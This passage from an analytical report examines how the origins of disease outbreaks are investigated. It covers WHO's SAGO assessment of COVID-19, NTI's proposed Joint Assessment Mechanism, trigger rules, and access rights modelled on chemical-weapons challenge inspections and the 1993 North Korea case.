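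### China's refusal of a second phase

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first known cases. On 22 July Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan, saying it showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science. China argued that the joint study had dealt with the laboratory question and that the next studies should take place in other countries.

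The 2020 terms partly supported China's position. Phase 2 was supposed to build on the results of Phase 1, in which the joint team had called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely and had not recommended an audit in Wuhan. The chronicle reproduced in China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) also describes the study's aim as identifying the virus's zoonotic source. But the terms also promised to keep every hypothesis open, and the "extremely unlikely" rating that China relied on had the least evidence behind it of anything in the report.

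### SAGO's role as an adviser

WHO responded by setting up SAGO, which it could do without China's agreement. Under its terms of reference, SAGO was to independently evaluate the available findings on COVID-19 and advise on the next studies. Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on the disease, stressed that SAGO would not organise missions to China or anywhere else, according to Free Malaysia Today's *‘Disease X’* (2021).

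Six of the 26 scientists WHO first proposed had taken part in the joint study, Health Policy Watch noted. WHO then reopened applications for three days to attract more people from fields such as biosafety, ethics and political science, according to the South China Morning Post. The final group had 27 members, including a Canadian biosafety inspector and the head of a Swiss biosafety centre, so it was better equipped than the 2021 team to judge any laboratory records it received.

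WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) published preliminary findings in June 2022. It considered an animal origin the best-supported explanation, but said key data were missing and recommended further investigation of a possible laboratory accident. According to a footnote, three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, disagreed with that recommendation because they saw no new evidence to justify it.

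### The framework for future outbreaks

SAGO's other task was to write a general guide for tracing the origin of any new pathogen, which WHO published in 2024. The framework lists six kinds of study:

- *Early investigations* look at the first known cases and clusters, collect samples at the suspected source and identify the pathogen so that laboratories can develop tests.
- *Human studies* establish how the disease spreads and what it does to patients, and search stored samples for earlier infections.
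- *Studies of contact between people and animals* look for the species in which the pathogen normally lives and for others that may have passed it on. They also check whether people have infected animals, which could mislead investigators.
- *Environmental and ecological studies* look for insects that carry the pathogen, other sources of infection and early traces in places such as sewage.
- *Genetic studies* compare samples to find the pathogen's closest relatives and work out how it changed and spread.
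- *Biosafety and biosecurity studies* check whether a failure in a laboratory or during other research could have caused the first cases.

The last item may be the most useful for a future dispute. In 2021, a request to examine Wuhan's laboratories implied that one of them was responsible. If governments accepted a laboratory check as a normal step after every new outbreak, asking for one would seem less like an accusation. But the framework is only guidance, and a government can still decline the check.

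### The assessment of June 2025

SAGO met 52 times between November 2021 and June 2025, 27 times in full session and 25 times in working groups. It relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, but also considered unpublished studies, intelligence assessments, and presentations by scientists from China and elsewhere. It spoke to journalists who had interviewed animal breeders and traders around Wuhan. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), SAGO acknowledged that it had no original raw data from any source.

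WHO asked several governments for more information on SAGO's behalf. The table lists the main requests and their results by the time of the assessment.

| Government | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | 508 genetic sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | Not released |
| China | Details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, including where they came from | Not provided |
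| China | Staff health records, safety audits and interviews at two Wuhan laboratories | Refused; China proposed investigating laboratories in other countries |
| United States | The data behind its published intelligence reports | Access not granted |
| Germany | Information used for a government report | Still preparing the report; promised to reply when it was finished |

Governments other than China's also withheld information, but China's records matter most because the first known patients lived there. China also considered its share of the work finished. In an April 2025 white paper, it maintained that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad, but SAGO found no new evidence in the paper to review.

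SAGO did not use the 2021 rating scale or attach probabilities to its conclusions.

| Hypothesis | Joint study, 2021 | SAGO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infection from an animal, directly or through an intermediate species | Direct: possible to likely. Intermediate species: likely to very likely | Best supported by the available evidence, but not conclusive |
| Accident in a laboratory or during fieldwork | Laboratory incident: extremely unlikely | Neither ruled out nor proven, because the information needed to assess it was missing |
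| Introduction on frozen food | Possible | No evidence to support it |
| Deliberate alteration of the virus, followed by a laboratory leak | Not rated | Not supported by scientific evidence |

SAGO called genetic traces from the Huanan market the most compelling evidence for an animal source. Independent scientists had found DNA from raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in stalls where swabs also contained the virus. This shows that susceptible animals were there, but not that any was infected. The closest known relatives of the virus, found in bats in Laos and China, are too different to be its direct source. Nobody has published tests of the farms that supplied the market, so SAGO could not tell whether people first caught the virus at the market or further up the supply chain.

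Chinese scientists told SAGO that none of their animal samples had tested positive. SAGO thought it unlikely that no animal in mainland China had caught the virus from people since the pandemic began, given how many had elsewhere. It also pointed out that the search through 76,253 patient records had used a definition that required typical lung damage, so it would inevitably have missed milder cases.

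WHO Director-General Tedros said in a news release that all hypotheses "must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). But the Saudi Gazette reported that Marietjie Venter, the South African virologist who chairs SAGO, called the laboratory hypothesis speculative and unsupported by scientific evidence. Both statements are consistent with SAGO's assessment, because the group had seen no evidence of a laboratory accident but had also been unable to look for any.

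China's refusal to release the records is weak evidence about the origin of COVID-19. A government with something to hide would withhold them, but so might one that resented the accusation or did not know what the records contained. US intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin, but suggested in 2021 that China's conduct partly reflected its own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead.

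SAGO had more information to assess when it considered whether the virus had been deliberately altered. The argument for alteration centres on the furin cleavage site, a short section of the spike protein that helps the virus infect human cells and is absent from its closest known relatives. SAGO noted that more distantly related coronaviruses have similar sites and could have acquired them naturally, but it accepted that the biology alone does not disprove human involvement.

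### Disagreement among the members

Of the 27 members, 23 signed the 2025 assessment. Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors. Carlos Morel of Brazil made the same request and resigned on 13 June, two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman of Cuba signed but objected to any evaluation of a possible laboratory incident.

Yang, Dedkov and Morel were the three who had objected to the laboratory studies in 2022. The assessment does not explain why they or Ly withdrew their names in 2025. Members serve in a personal capacity, so it would be unfair to assume they were following their governments' wishes. But Yang and Dedkov had also been on the joint team that called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, which put them in the awkward position of reviewing their own conclusion.

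The same 23 members later published *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026) in *Nature*, summarising what they call the world's first comprehensive investigation into how a pandemic started. SAGO covered a wide enough range of evidence to justify "comprehensive", but "investigation" is a more generous description because its members could not inspect the market, the farms or the laboratories.

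### What SAGO added

SAGO arguably added little to what independent researchers had already found. Its strongest evidence for an animal origin came from their papers, so anyone who had followed the journals closely could probably have reached much the same conclusion. It learned about some of the Huanan market data only after scientists outside China had found and analysed them in 2023, more than three years after Chinese officials took the samples.

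SAGO answers that it could analyse only the evidence available to it. This is a good defence of its members, but it also shows the limits of an advisory group. An independent panel can judge evidence more credibly than a government or a researcher defending a theory, but appointing one does not produce more evidence.

SAGO and WHO's secretariat made some contributions of their own. Studies of stored blood and sewage in Italy had suggested that the virus was circulating there before the outbreak in Wuhan, which would have supported the idea that it came to China from abroad. WHO arranged for a laboratory in the Netherlands to retest samples from these studies, and the laboratory could not confirm the results. This modest investigation was possible because the scientists who held the samples shared them.

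The joint team had treated a lack of evidence as grounds for rating a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". SAGO also corrected this assessment, saying that it did not have the information to judge.

### The second term, 2026–28

In July 2025, WHO invited applications for the second term of its Scientific Advisory Group. *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026), dated 27 April, proposed 24 people for two-year terms and gave the public until 11 May to comment before the appointments became final. WHO considered technical expertise, geographical balance and gender in selecting them.

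Eight of the 24 members come from the first group, and all eight signed the 2025 assessment. They include Venter, the vice-chair Jean-Claude Manuguerra of France, and the German virologist Christian Drosten. None of the 24 works in mainland China or Russia, though one is at the University of Hong Kong. This may make it easier for the group to agree, but also for Beijing to dismiss a future report on COVID-19.

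According to the notice, the group covers emerging and re-emerging pathogens in general, so COVID-19 is only part of its work. The second-term group does not appear to have published any assessment by early October 2026. SAGO has offered to revise its conclusions if new evidence arrives, and it thinks some of the outstanding studies are still feasible. Researchers could test stored patient and animal samples from late 2019 and trace the trade routes that supplied the Huanan market. Much of that work would have to take place in China, with the government's permission.

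## When an investigation starts: triggers and the proposed Joint Assessment Mechanism

WHO's team reached Wuhan more than a year after the first known cases of COVID-19, partly because WHO had no rule for when to look into the origin of an outbreak. A trigger is a rule for who may start an investigation, on what evidence and by whose decision. Existing triggers are poorly suited to disputed biological events because those that could lead to a site visit require either an accusation or the host government's agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has proposed the Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM), a UN body that could start work on an unexplained outbreak before any state has accused another.

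### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger needs someone to request an investigation and offer some evidence, someone to decide on the request, and a default for when the decision-maker is deadlocked or does nothing. The BWC's 2001 draft protocol, for example, had opposite defaults for investigating outbreaks and suspected laboratories.

| Procedure | Who may ask | Evidence needed | Who decides | Default |
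|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSGM | Any UN member state | An allegation of use, with whatever details are available | The Secretary-General | Wait, though the guidelines favour sending a team once a request is credible |
| BWC formal consultation | Any state party | A stated concern | Nobody; the depositaries must convene the meeting | Proceed |
| BWC complaint | Any state party | A finding that another party is in breach | The Security Council | Wait |
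| Draft protocol of 2001: field investigation | A state party | Reasons to think an outbreak was not natural | The Executive Council | Proceed |
| Draft protocol of 2001: facility investigation | A state party | Reasons to suspect prohibited work | The Executive Council | Wait |
| WHO verification | WHO itself | Any report that WHO thinks worth checking | WHO | Proceed; the government must reply |
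| WHO origins study | WHO's members or secretariat | No set standard | WHO and the host government | Wait |

In general, the easier a procedure is to start, the less the host has to do. WHO can question a government based on a news story, and any BWC party can obtain a meeting, but in both cases the government only has to talk. The field investigations in the draft protocol, which governments never adopted, were the exception because they would have sent inspectors into the country by default.

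### False starts and late starts

A mistaken or malicious claim can trigger an investigation. The accused country may then lose trade and tourists while foreigners ask to see its laboratory records, and the inquiry itself makes the claim look more plausible than it is. An accuser who only wants publicity gets it whatever the result. If this happened several times, governments would have a good excuse to turn away the next team.

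An investigation can also start too late. Nobody is known to have sampled live raccoon dogs at the Huanan market, although they are among the animals most likely to have carried the COVID-19 virus. "That evidence is gone now," said Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, in an article excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Requiring more evidence before an investigation starts reduces false starts but makes late ones more common, because much of the evidence only appears once somebody investigates. False starts are easier to repair than late ones. Investigators can drop a mistaken inquiry after a week, with little harm done if they kept it quiet, but they cannot take blood from an animal that traders have already slaughtered. This favours starting early, as long as the first steps are inexpensive and investigators accuse nobody at that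 stage.

### What a warning sign is worth

The first steps should accuse nobody, because most outbreaks that look suspicious may still be natural. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 outbreak in 1,000 is not natural, and that a warning sign, such as a disease appearing far from its usual range, accompanies 80 per cent of those outbreaks and 5 per cent of natural ones. Only about 1.6 per cent of outbreaks with the warning sign would then be something other than natural.

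Out of 100,000 outbreaks, 100 would not be natural, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the 99,900 natural outbreaks, 4,995 would show it too. Of the 5,075 outbreaks with the sign, 80, or about 1.6 per cent, would not be natural. The sign raises the probability that an outbreak is not natural sixteenfold, but a government that made an accusation every time it saw the sign would be wrong about 62 times for each time it was right.

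If investigators then looked for a second sign that was equally good and independent of the first, about 20 per cent of the outbreaks showing both would not be natural. With a third such sign, the share would be about 80 per cent. However, only 51 of the 100 real cases would show all three, so investigators who insisted on three signs would miss nearly half of them. Real warning signs are also rarely independent. For example, a traveller who brings home a tropical virus can cause an outbreak in both an unusual place and an unusual season.

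Nobody knows what share of outbreaks are not natural, and it probably varies. It might be higher in a city with a laboratory that studies the pathogen. If the share were 1 in 100, the same single sign would mean a probability of about 14 per cent that the outbreak was not natural, which would justify a closer look but still not an accusation.

NTI's *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (2021) describes an exercise about a fictional terrorist attack with an engineered monkeypox virus, set in May 2022. That month, a real outbreak of mpox, as WHO now calls the disease, began spreading in countries where it had been rare. Some people online took the timing as proof of a plot, but genetic studies traced the virus to a strain that had circulated in Nigeria for years.

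The first stage of an investigation should therefore be practical for officials to carry out thousands of times for every few dozen real cases. They could sequence the pathogen, interview the first patients, and ask hospitals, markets and laboratories to keep their samples and records. Anyone considering an accusation should wait for those results.

### The Joint Assessment Mechanism

The idea for JAM came out of an exercise that NTI held in Munich in February 2020. Current and former officials faced a fictional influenza virus that showed signs of engineering and killed more than 50 million people. It had leaked accidentally from a secret weapons laboratory. NTI reported that no international institution had the authority to gather information about a pathogen's origin early in an outbreak. The UNSGM would not have applied, since nobody had used a weapon.

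NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism*, a white paper written after November 2023, gives the fullest account of the proposal. JAM's mandate would be to "establish the facts regarding the origins of an unusual outbreak". It would investigate who and what the outbreak had affected, and what had happened, where and how. The white paper does not list who was responsible among these questions, so JAM would be a fact-finding body.

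JAM would be part of the Secretary-General's office. NTI argues that this would help member states trust it as an honest broker and let the Secretary-General switch it on and off and borrow people from WHO and the UNSGM. A case would go through these stages:

1. Between emergencies, a small permanent unit would analyse data on outbreaks and risky research, and brief the Secretary-General.
2. When an outbreak began, WHO would usually investigate first. If the origin was clearly natural, WHO would complete the assessment alone.
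3. If the origin was unclear, the Secretary-General could activate JAM, either because WHO had asked for help or on his or her own initiative.
4. JAM would work out what information was missing and try to get it. If this required a field mission, it could use the capabilities of WHO, the UNSGM or another international body.
5. If the outbreak then looked natural, WHO would take over again. If it looked deliberate, the UNSGM could take the case, provided that a member state made a formal allegation. After an accident, the Secretary-General would decide what to do next.

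Uncertainty about an event's origin would be sufficient grounds for starting JAM. NTI wanted a threshold low enough to meet quickly in an emergency but high enough to exclude frivolous cases. The white paper does not define that threshold, because NTI prefers flexible practices to detailed procedures. JAM would still not start until the Secretary-General acted.

The handover to the UNSGM could also fail. The white paper accepts that if JAM found an attack likely but no state wanted to make the allegation, the matter would end as it does now. That could easily happen if the suspect were a powerful country.

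### Staff and sources of information

JAM's permanent unit would work with an international roster of inspectors. The unit's staff would include a liaison officer employed by WHO, according to NTI's announcement of the white paper. UN peacekeeping missions or field offices would provide transport and other logistics for site visits, and JAM would use existing UN and WHO arrangements for laboratories, training and chain of custody.

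The unit would combine two kinds of data. The first, genetic sequences and the places and dates of cases, would come from WHO, governments and services such as HealthMap, which tracks outbreaks online. The second would be mostly public information about people and organisations, including social media, satellite images, scientific papers and financial transactions. This second kind could show where high-containment laboratories are, which of them do especially risky research, and where terrorist groups are active.

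The permanent unit may be the most valuable part of the design, because its analysts would already know what is normal in a region when an outbreak started. But official information about laboratories is incomplete. *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness* (Independent Panel, 2025) notes that fewer than half of the BWC's parties have submitted a report in any single year. Governments also keep their best intelligence to themselves. *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel* (Millard, 2026) reports that in February 2026 WHO was still urging the United States to share any intelligence it might have on the origin of COVID-19.

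NTI emphasises artificial intelligence and other new tools for analysing these data. Better tools would help, but they may not address the main cause of delay. *Pandemic Origins*, a summary published by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices, attributes slow investigations to problems such as a lack of biological samples and too few trained investigators, rather than to the technology.

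In *Identifying Outbreak Origins*, Korol imagines JAM investigating a cattle virus that spreads to people and kills 120 million. JAM's analysts spot signs of a threat from a hostile neighbouring country before local health officials raise the alarm, and the virus's genome then appears to have been tampered with. The Secretary-General sends inspectors to a laboratory in that country, where they find a secret weapons programme. This gives a UN member state enough evidence to make an allegation, and the UNSGM takes over.

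The story shows clearly how the stages connect, but it skips the hardest one, which is gaining access. The hostile country had hacked its neighbour's disease databases to hide the truth, yet it apparently lets UN inspectors into the laboratory. The early warning is also optimistic, because analysts who scan social media and bank transfers for rare attacks will get mostly false alarms, for the same reason as in the calculation above.

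### How the proposal has changed, and where it stands

NTI first proposed the Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM) in 2020 as a rapid-reaction team that could start work within 48 hours of UN authorization, under a permanent facilitator in the Secretary-General's office. It would have been more intensive than an ordinary WHO mission. In the November 2021 report, NTI proposed that the General Assembly vote to create JAM, to give it legitimacy.

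In the later white paper, NTI instead preferred that the Secretary-General set up JAM on his own authority, with broad support from governments but no vote. NTI thinks this is more feasible in the current political climate and would make JAM easier to adapt later. NTI's *New Digital Report Warns that World is Not Prepared* also addresses its recommendation to the Secretary-General. However, a future Secretary-General could close JAM just as easily, whereas a body with the Assembly's backing might survive such an attempt. António Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

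The JAM proposal has also become more modest. The white paper describes JAM mainly as a link between WHO and the UNSGM, and says it should avoid building too much administration of its own. According to the white paper, preparing a field mission would take at least weeks, and WHO would often have people on site already. NTI's project page keeps the 48-hour target for launching an assessment. The two timelines are compatible if the assessment begins with desk work, but a government reading about "48 hours" might expect inspectors to arrive within that time.

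JAM does not exist yet. In July 2026 NTI's project page still described it as a proposal that needed a broad coalition of governments. NTI consulted two groups of experts on how JAM would share data with WHO and what it would do between outbreaks. In November 2023 Austria's ambassador to the United Nations, Alexander Marschik, hosted a discussion of the proposal in New York. According to NTI, representatives of 16 countries attended.

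The UN's recent work on pandemics shows little sign of that coalition. On 25 September 2026, governments failed to agree on a declaration about preparedness. The draft covered financing, laboratories and access to medicines, among other subjects, but the provisions listed in ETV Bharat's *UN Tries To Build Momentum On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) do not include a mechanism for investigating origins. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft for other reasons, so an origins mechanism would have added another dispute.

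### Objections to JAM

One objection is that JAM would duplicate the work of WHO, SAGO and the UNSGM. NTI replies that JAM would fill the gap between these bodies, connect them and borrow from them. This reply is most convincing for accidents, but the white paper is also vaguest about accidents, since it leaves the next step to the Secretary-General. Responding to a laboratory leak would require at least a plan for publishing the findings and helping the country fix its safety problems.

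JAM could also become politicised. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a Secretary-General's appointment or reappointment, which gives the Secretary-General a reason to avoid investigating them. And some governments would see a UN office that studied satellite images and bank transfers to work out the intent behind laboratories' work as an intelligence agency. To address these concerns, NTI proposes recruiting experts from many countries, checking each result by more than one method, and being open about the evidence. Kane and Yassif argued in The Hill that better assessments based on evidence would take attention away from the most polarising voices.

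In the white paper, JAM is meant to spare WHO the political fights that an origins inquiry can cause. One participant in NTI's 2021 exercise called WHO a firefighter rather than a police officer. But WHO would also pass data to JAM and place an employee there. A government that distrusted JAM might start telling WHO less, and outbreak response would suffer. The two bodies would need a clear rule about which data WHO could pass on without the country's permission.

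The white paper does not estimate what JAM would cost. A small unit that borrows its aircraft and laboratories should be cheap compared with even a minor epidemic, so the expense alone is a weak objection. Competition for money is a more serious objection, because JAM would probably depend on the same few Western donors as the UNSGM, and those donors are already short of funds. If JAM took money from UNSGM training, it would have fewer capable people to borrow. NTI calls for significantly more investment in the UNSGM alongside JAM.

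The most damaging objection to JAM is that the host country could refuse to cooperate, and JAM's supporters do not claim to have solved this problem. Kane and Yassif (2022), in *A Better Way to Detect the Origins of a Pandemic*, call the suspected country's cooperation a core challenge. The white paper lists incentives to cooperate as an open question and suggests looking for ways to collect data remotely.

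Supporters can point to some benefits for a host with nothing to hide. *Establishing a Joint Assessment Mechanism for Enhanced Biosafety and Security*, published by APLN, a network of security experts in the Asia-Pacific, argues that a finding of natural origin could quell suspicion, while a country that had suffered an accident could get help with laboratory safety. It also argues that JAM would deter attackers by making them more likely to be caught. Deterrence is less certain, because JAM would have no mandate to name attackers.

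A government that does not know what happened in its own laboratories could lose a great deal if an investigation found a leak, and the Joint Assessment Mechanism (JAM) would offer it little in return for cooperating. JAM would make an investigation easier to start, but a reluctant government could still refuse to let investigators into the country.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A discretionary trigger, such as JAM's, lets a person or council decide whether to start an investigation. An automatic trigger starts one when an outbreak crosses a threshold that governments agreed on beforehand. When an event is disputed, an automatic trigger means that no official has to risk offending a powerful country. The host country also has less reason to feel singled out, because the same rule applies to everyone.

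The number of deaths is a poor threshold for starting an investigation, though it is the most obvious one. In the first stage of NTI's 2021 exercise, the fictional country had 1,421 monkeypox cases and only four deaths. The outbreak was already suspicious because the disease did not occur there naturally and the strain had mutations that made it resistant to vaccines. Seven months later, 1.3 million people had died. As one participant pointed out, deaths lag behind events when cases are growing exponentially.

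The number of deaths also measures how severe an outbreak is, which has little to do with how it started. A large Ebola epidemic would cross almost any threshold without much reason to doubt its natural origin. The 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk caused at least 66 deaths, and a threshold of 100 might have missed it. The host government produces the count, so it could keep the official figure below the threshold. Cases abroad are harder to hide, but they appear only after the disease has spread.

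A threshold based on unusual features would work better. It might require both a cluster of severe cases and a pathogen that is either unknown or far outside its known range. Outbreaks would often meet this threshold, and the calculation above suggests that most of them would be natural, so meeting it should start only the cheap first stage. A person or council could then decide whether to take more intrusive steps, such as entering a laboratory.

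Participants in the 2021 exercise made a similar point about WHO's emergency declarations. At the time, WHO could either declare an international emergency or not, which encouraged officials to wait until they were sure. The participants preferred a graded scale like the one for hurricanes. The same reasoning applies to investigating origins, because officials would find it easier to authorise a small early step than a full investigation.

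### Wuhan and Ukraine

According to APLN, JAM is meant for future outbreaks and would not reopen the question of COVID-19's origin. Still, the Wuhan outbreak is an example of the kind of case JAM is meant to address. Koblentz (2024) told the US Senate that a natural spillover was the most likely cause but that a research-related origin could not be ruled out.

The date on which an investigation in Wuhan could have started depends heavily on the trigger:

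| Trigger | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Cluster of severe illness with an unknown cause | 31 December 2019, when Wuhan's notice about pneumonia cases appeared |
| First confirmed case outside China | 13 January 2020 |
| 100 reported deaths (an arbitrary threshold) | Last week of January 2020 |
| WHO asks for an origins assessment after declaring an international emergency | 30 January 2020 at the earliest |

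Only the first of these comes before 1 January, when officials closed the market. Even then, investigators would have had about a day, so they would have needed Chinese officials to sample the animals and keep the records for them. The last row is one of the routes the white paper suggests for activating JAM. A Secretary-General could have acted sooner, but this would have meant questioning a permanent member of the Security Council about an outbreak that had so far killed very few people. On this timetable, an automatic request to preserve evidence would have been more useful than a discretionary decision to send a team.

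Russia's 2022 claims about Ukrainian laboratories risked starting an unwarranted investigation. There was no unusual outbreak, so the claims would not have set off an automatic trigger based on cases or symptoms. This seems the right result, given how weak the evidence was. A discretionary trigger would have exposed the Secretary-General to pressure from Russia to investigate and from Western governments to refuse.

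Kane and Yassif cited those claims in April 2022 as a sign of gaps in the world's defences against biological threats. JAM would not have filled this particular gap, because its proposed mandate covers outbreaks and the dispute was over what laboratories were doing. It better fits their other worry, that Russia might secretly use a biological weapon and blame Ukraine. If people had fallen ill, each side would probably have accused the other. JAM could then have begun by examining the patients and the pathogen, and Ukraine would have had good reason to let the investigators in.

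## Access to sites, people and records agreed in advance

Even after an investigation has started, investigators need the host government's permission for almost everything they do. A state can give much of that permission in advance by joining a treaty that settles who may enter, where and how quickly. The most detailed example is challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member send OPCW inspectors to any place on another member's territory. The right has existed since 1997, but no member has used it.

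### What investigators need

A government can grant an origin inquiry some kinds of access and withhold others. Investigators first need visas and permission to bring in their equipment. At a market, farm or laboratory, they need to choose for themselves which rooms to enter and what to swab. In hospitals, they need to examine patients and read individual patient files. The joint study team in Wuhan could not take such files away and analyse them.

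A laboratory's freezer contents, notebooks and staff health records could show whether its scientists held the pathogen and whether one of them fell ill early. Investigators also need to talk to staff without an official in the room. They need to take samples out of the country, since otherwise everyone has to trust the host country's laboratories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* grant much of this access in advance. Each member gives inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, and names points of entry from which a team can reach any site within 12 hours. Inspectors have diplomatic protection and may read any records they consider relevant. If they send samples abroad, at least two approved laboratories must analyse them. For alleged attacks, the Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* add a right to enter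 hospitals and refugee camps.

The general rules are weaker on interviews and sampling. Government representatives may sit in on interviews and object to questions, although the inspectors can report a refusal to answer. The host's staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch. These rules may be good enough at a chemical plant, where residues can show that a nervous witness's account is wrong. But after a laboratory accident, the best evidence may be a technician's account, which few technicians would give in front of an official.

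### Challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows a member to request a challenge inspection to settle a question about another member's compliance. The requesting member must name the site and explain its concern, but the treaty sets no standard of evidence.

A request for a challenge inspection goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so an absence helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002),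 the record of a 2002 workshop of 28 experts, calls a blocking vote extremely unlikely.

The timetable below comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. It applies to a site that the host has never declared to the OPCW, and the hours run from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect |
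| Hour 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| By hour 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter, where inspectors start watching the exits and may sample air and soil just outside |
| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate the perimeter; if they cannot agree, the host's version stands |
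| By hour 108 | The host must give access inside the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours | The team inspects; the host may agree to an extension |

A host given the minimum notice could wait five days after learning the location before letting anyone in. Tucker records that the US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours as an absolute right, though others disputed this. Most declared sites must open much faster. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing and planning may then take no more than three hours.

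The inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can empty the site during the delay. They may check departing trucks, but the treaty exempts people on foot and personal cars. In one trial inspection, the team arrived during a shift change, when dozens of vehicles were leaving the factory. It could not check them all, so it concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. That was sensible for a chemical plant, but someone could have taken documents out in any of the cars.

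After the inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the costs.

### Managed access

Managed access, the negotiation over what inspectors may see inside a site, works much as it would have under the BWC's draft protocol. The host can cover equipment or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, as long as it tries to address their concern another way, such as by letting them look into a room from the doorway. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, it may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

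Random selection is more likely to detect a large programme than a small one. Suppose inspectors may enter 5 of a building's 20 rooms, chosen at random. If 4 of the rooms contain evidence, the inspectors have about a 72 per cent chance of entering at least one of them. If all the evidence is in a single freezer room, the chance falls to 25 per cent.

Britain tested managed access at its own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. In one trial, the host undermined its own case by shutting the accuser's observer in a small room, and the observer called a press conference to complain of a cover-up. These exercises are encouraging, but both sides wanted them to succeed. Trials in Britain and elsewhere also used teams of only about ten, and a large site could need many more.

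### Why no state has requested one

A country that requests an inspection is publicly accusing another, and may have to reveal intelligence to support the accusation. The accused can respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser, and will claim to be innocent if the inspectors find nothing. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection.

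The experts at the 2002 workshop thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, because the procedure would then seem normal. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that none had yet taken place and warned that each further year of disuse raises expectations for the first. A government that requested an inspection merely because it was worried would now set off an unprecedented diplomatic event.

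Governments also had less confrontational options. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues for an inspection after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. But the OPCW already had its Fact-Finding Mission for Syria. According to an International Peace Institute factsheet, the Director-General had agreed the mission's terms with the Syrian government. Using the mission spared other governments from making a formal challenge, but it left Syria with more control over access.

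Syria also had weapons it had never declared. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. Information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 possible sites besides the 26 that Assad had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions, and that the government has handed over more than 100,000 documents. A challenge inspection might have missed the munitions, since the accuser would have had to know where to look, but nobody requested one in the eleven years that Assad's Syria was a member.

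Challenge inspections may have deterred some violations, though deterrence would leave no trace. Their deterrent value depends on governments believing that someone might request one, and on the OPCW being able to respond. In October 2026 its Director-General warned that late payments, particularly from the United States, might force it to cut back core activities.

### North Korea, 1993

Nuclear inspections provide the closest test of what happens when a country refuses access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it can ask for a special inspection if the information a country provides seems inadequate. Inspectors normally need the country's consent to visit extra locations, but if the IAEA's Board of Governors declares access essential and urgent, a country that refuses breaches its safeguards agreement.

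North Korea accepted IAEA inspections in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples from its Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested several operations, so it might have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store waste from the separation. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites.

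North Korea refused access to the two sites, saying they were military. The Board backed Blix, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, but kept the two sites closed.

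In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. It also delayed access to the disputed sites for years. The deal collapsed before inspectors saw the sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Because the right of access had been agreed in advance, the refusal led to a formal finding of breach within seven weeks, whereas China broke no agreement when it declined a second phase of WHO's study in 2021. But the inspectors never got in, and other governments decided that freezing the reactor mattered more than learning its history. They might make a similar choice during a pandemic if the suspected country had vaccines or patient data that they needed.

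### What carries over to biology

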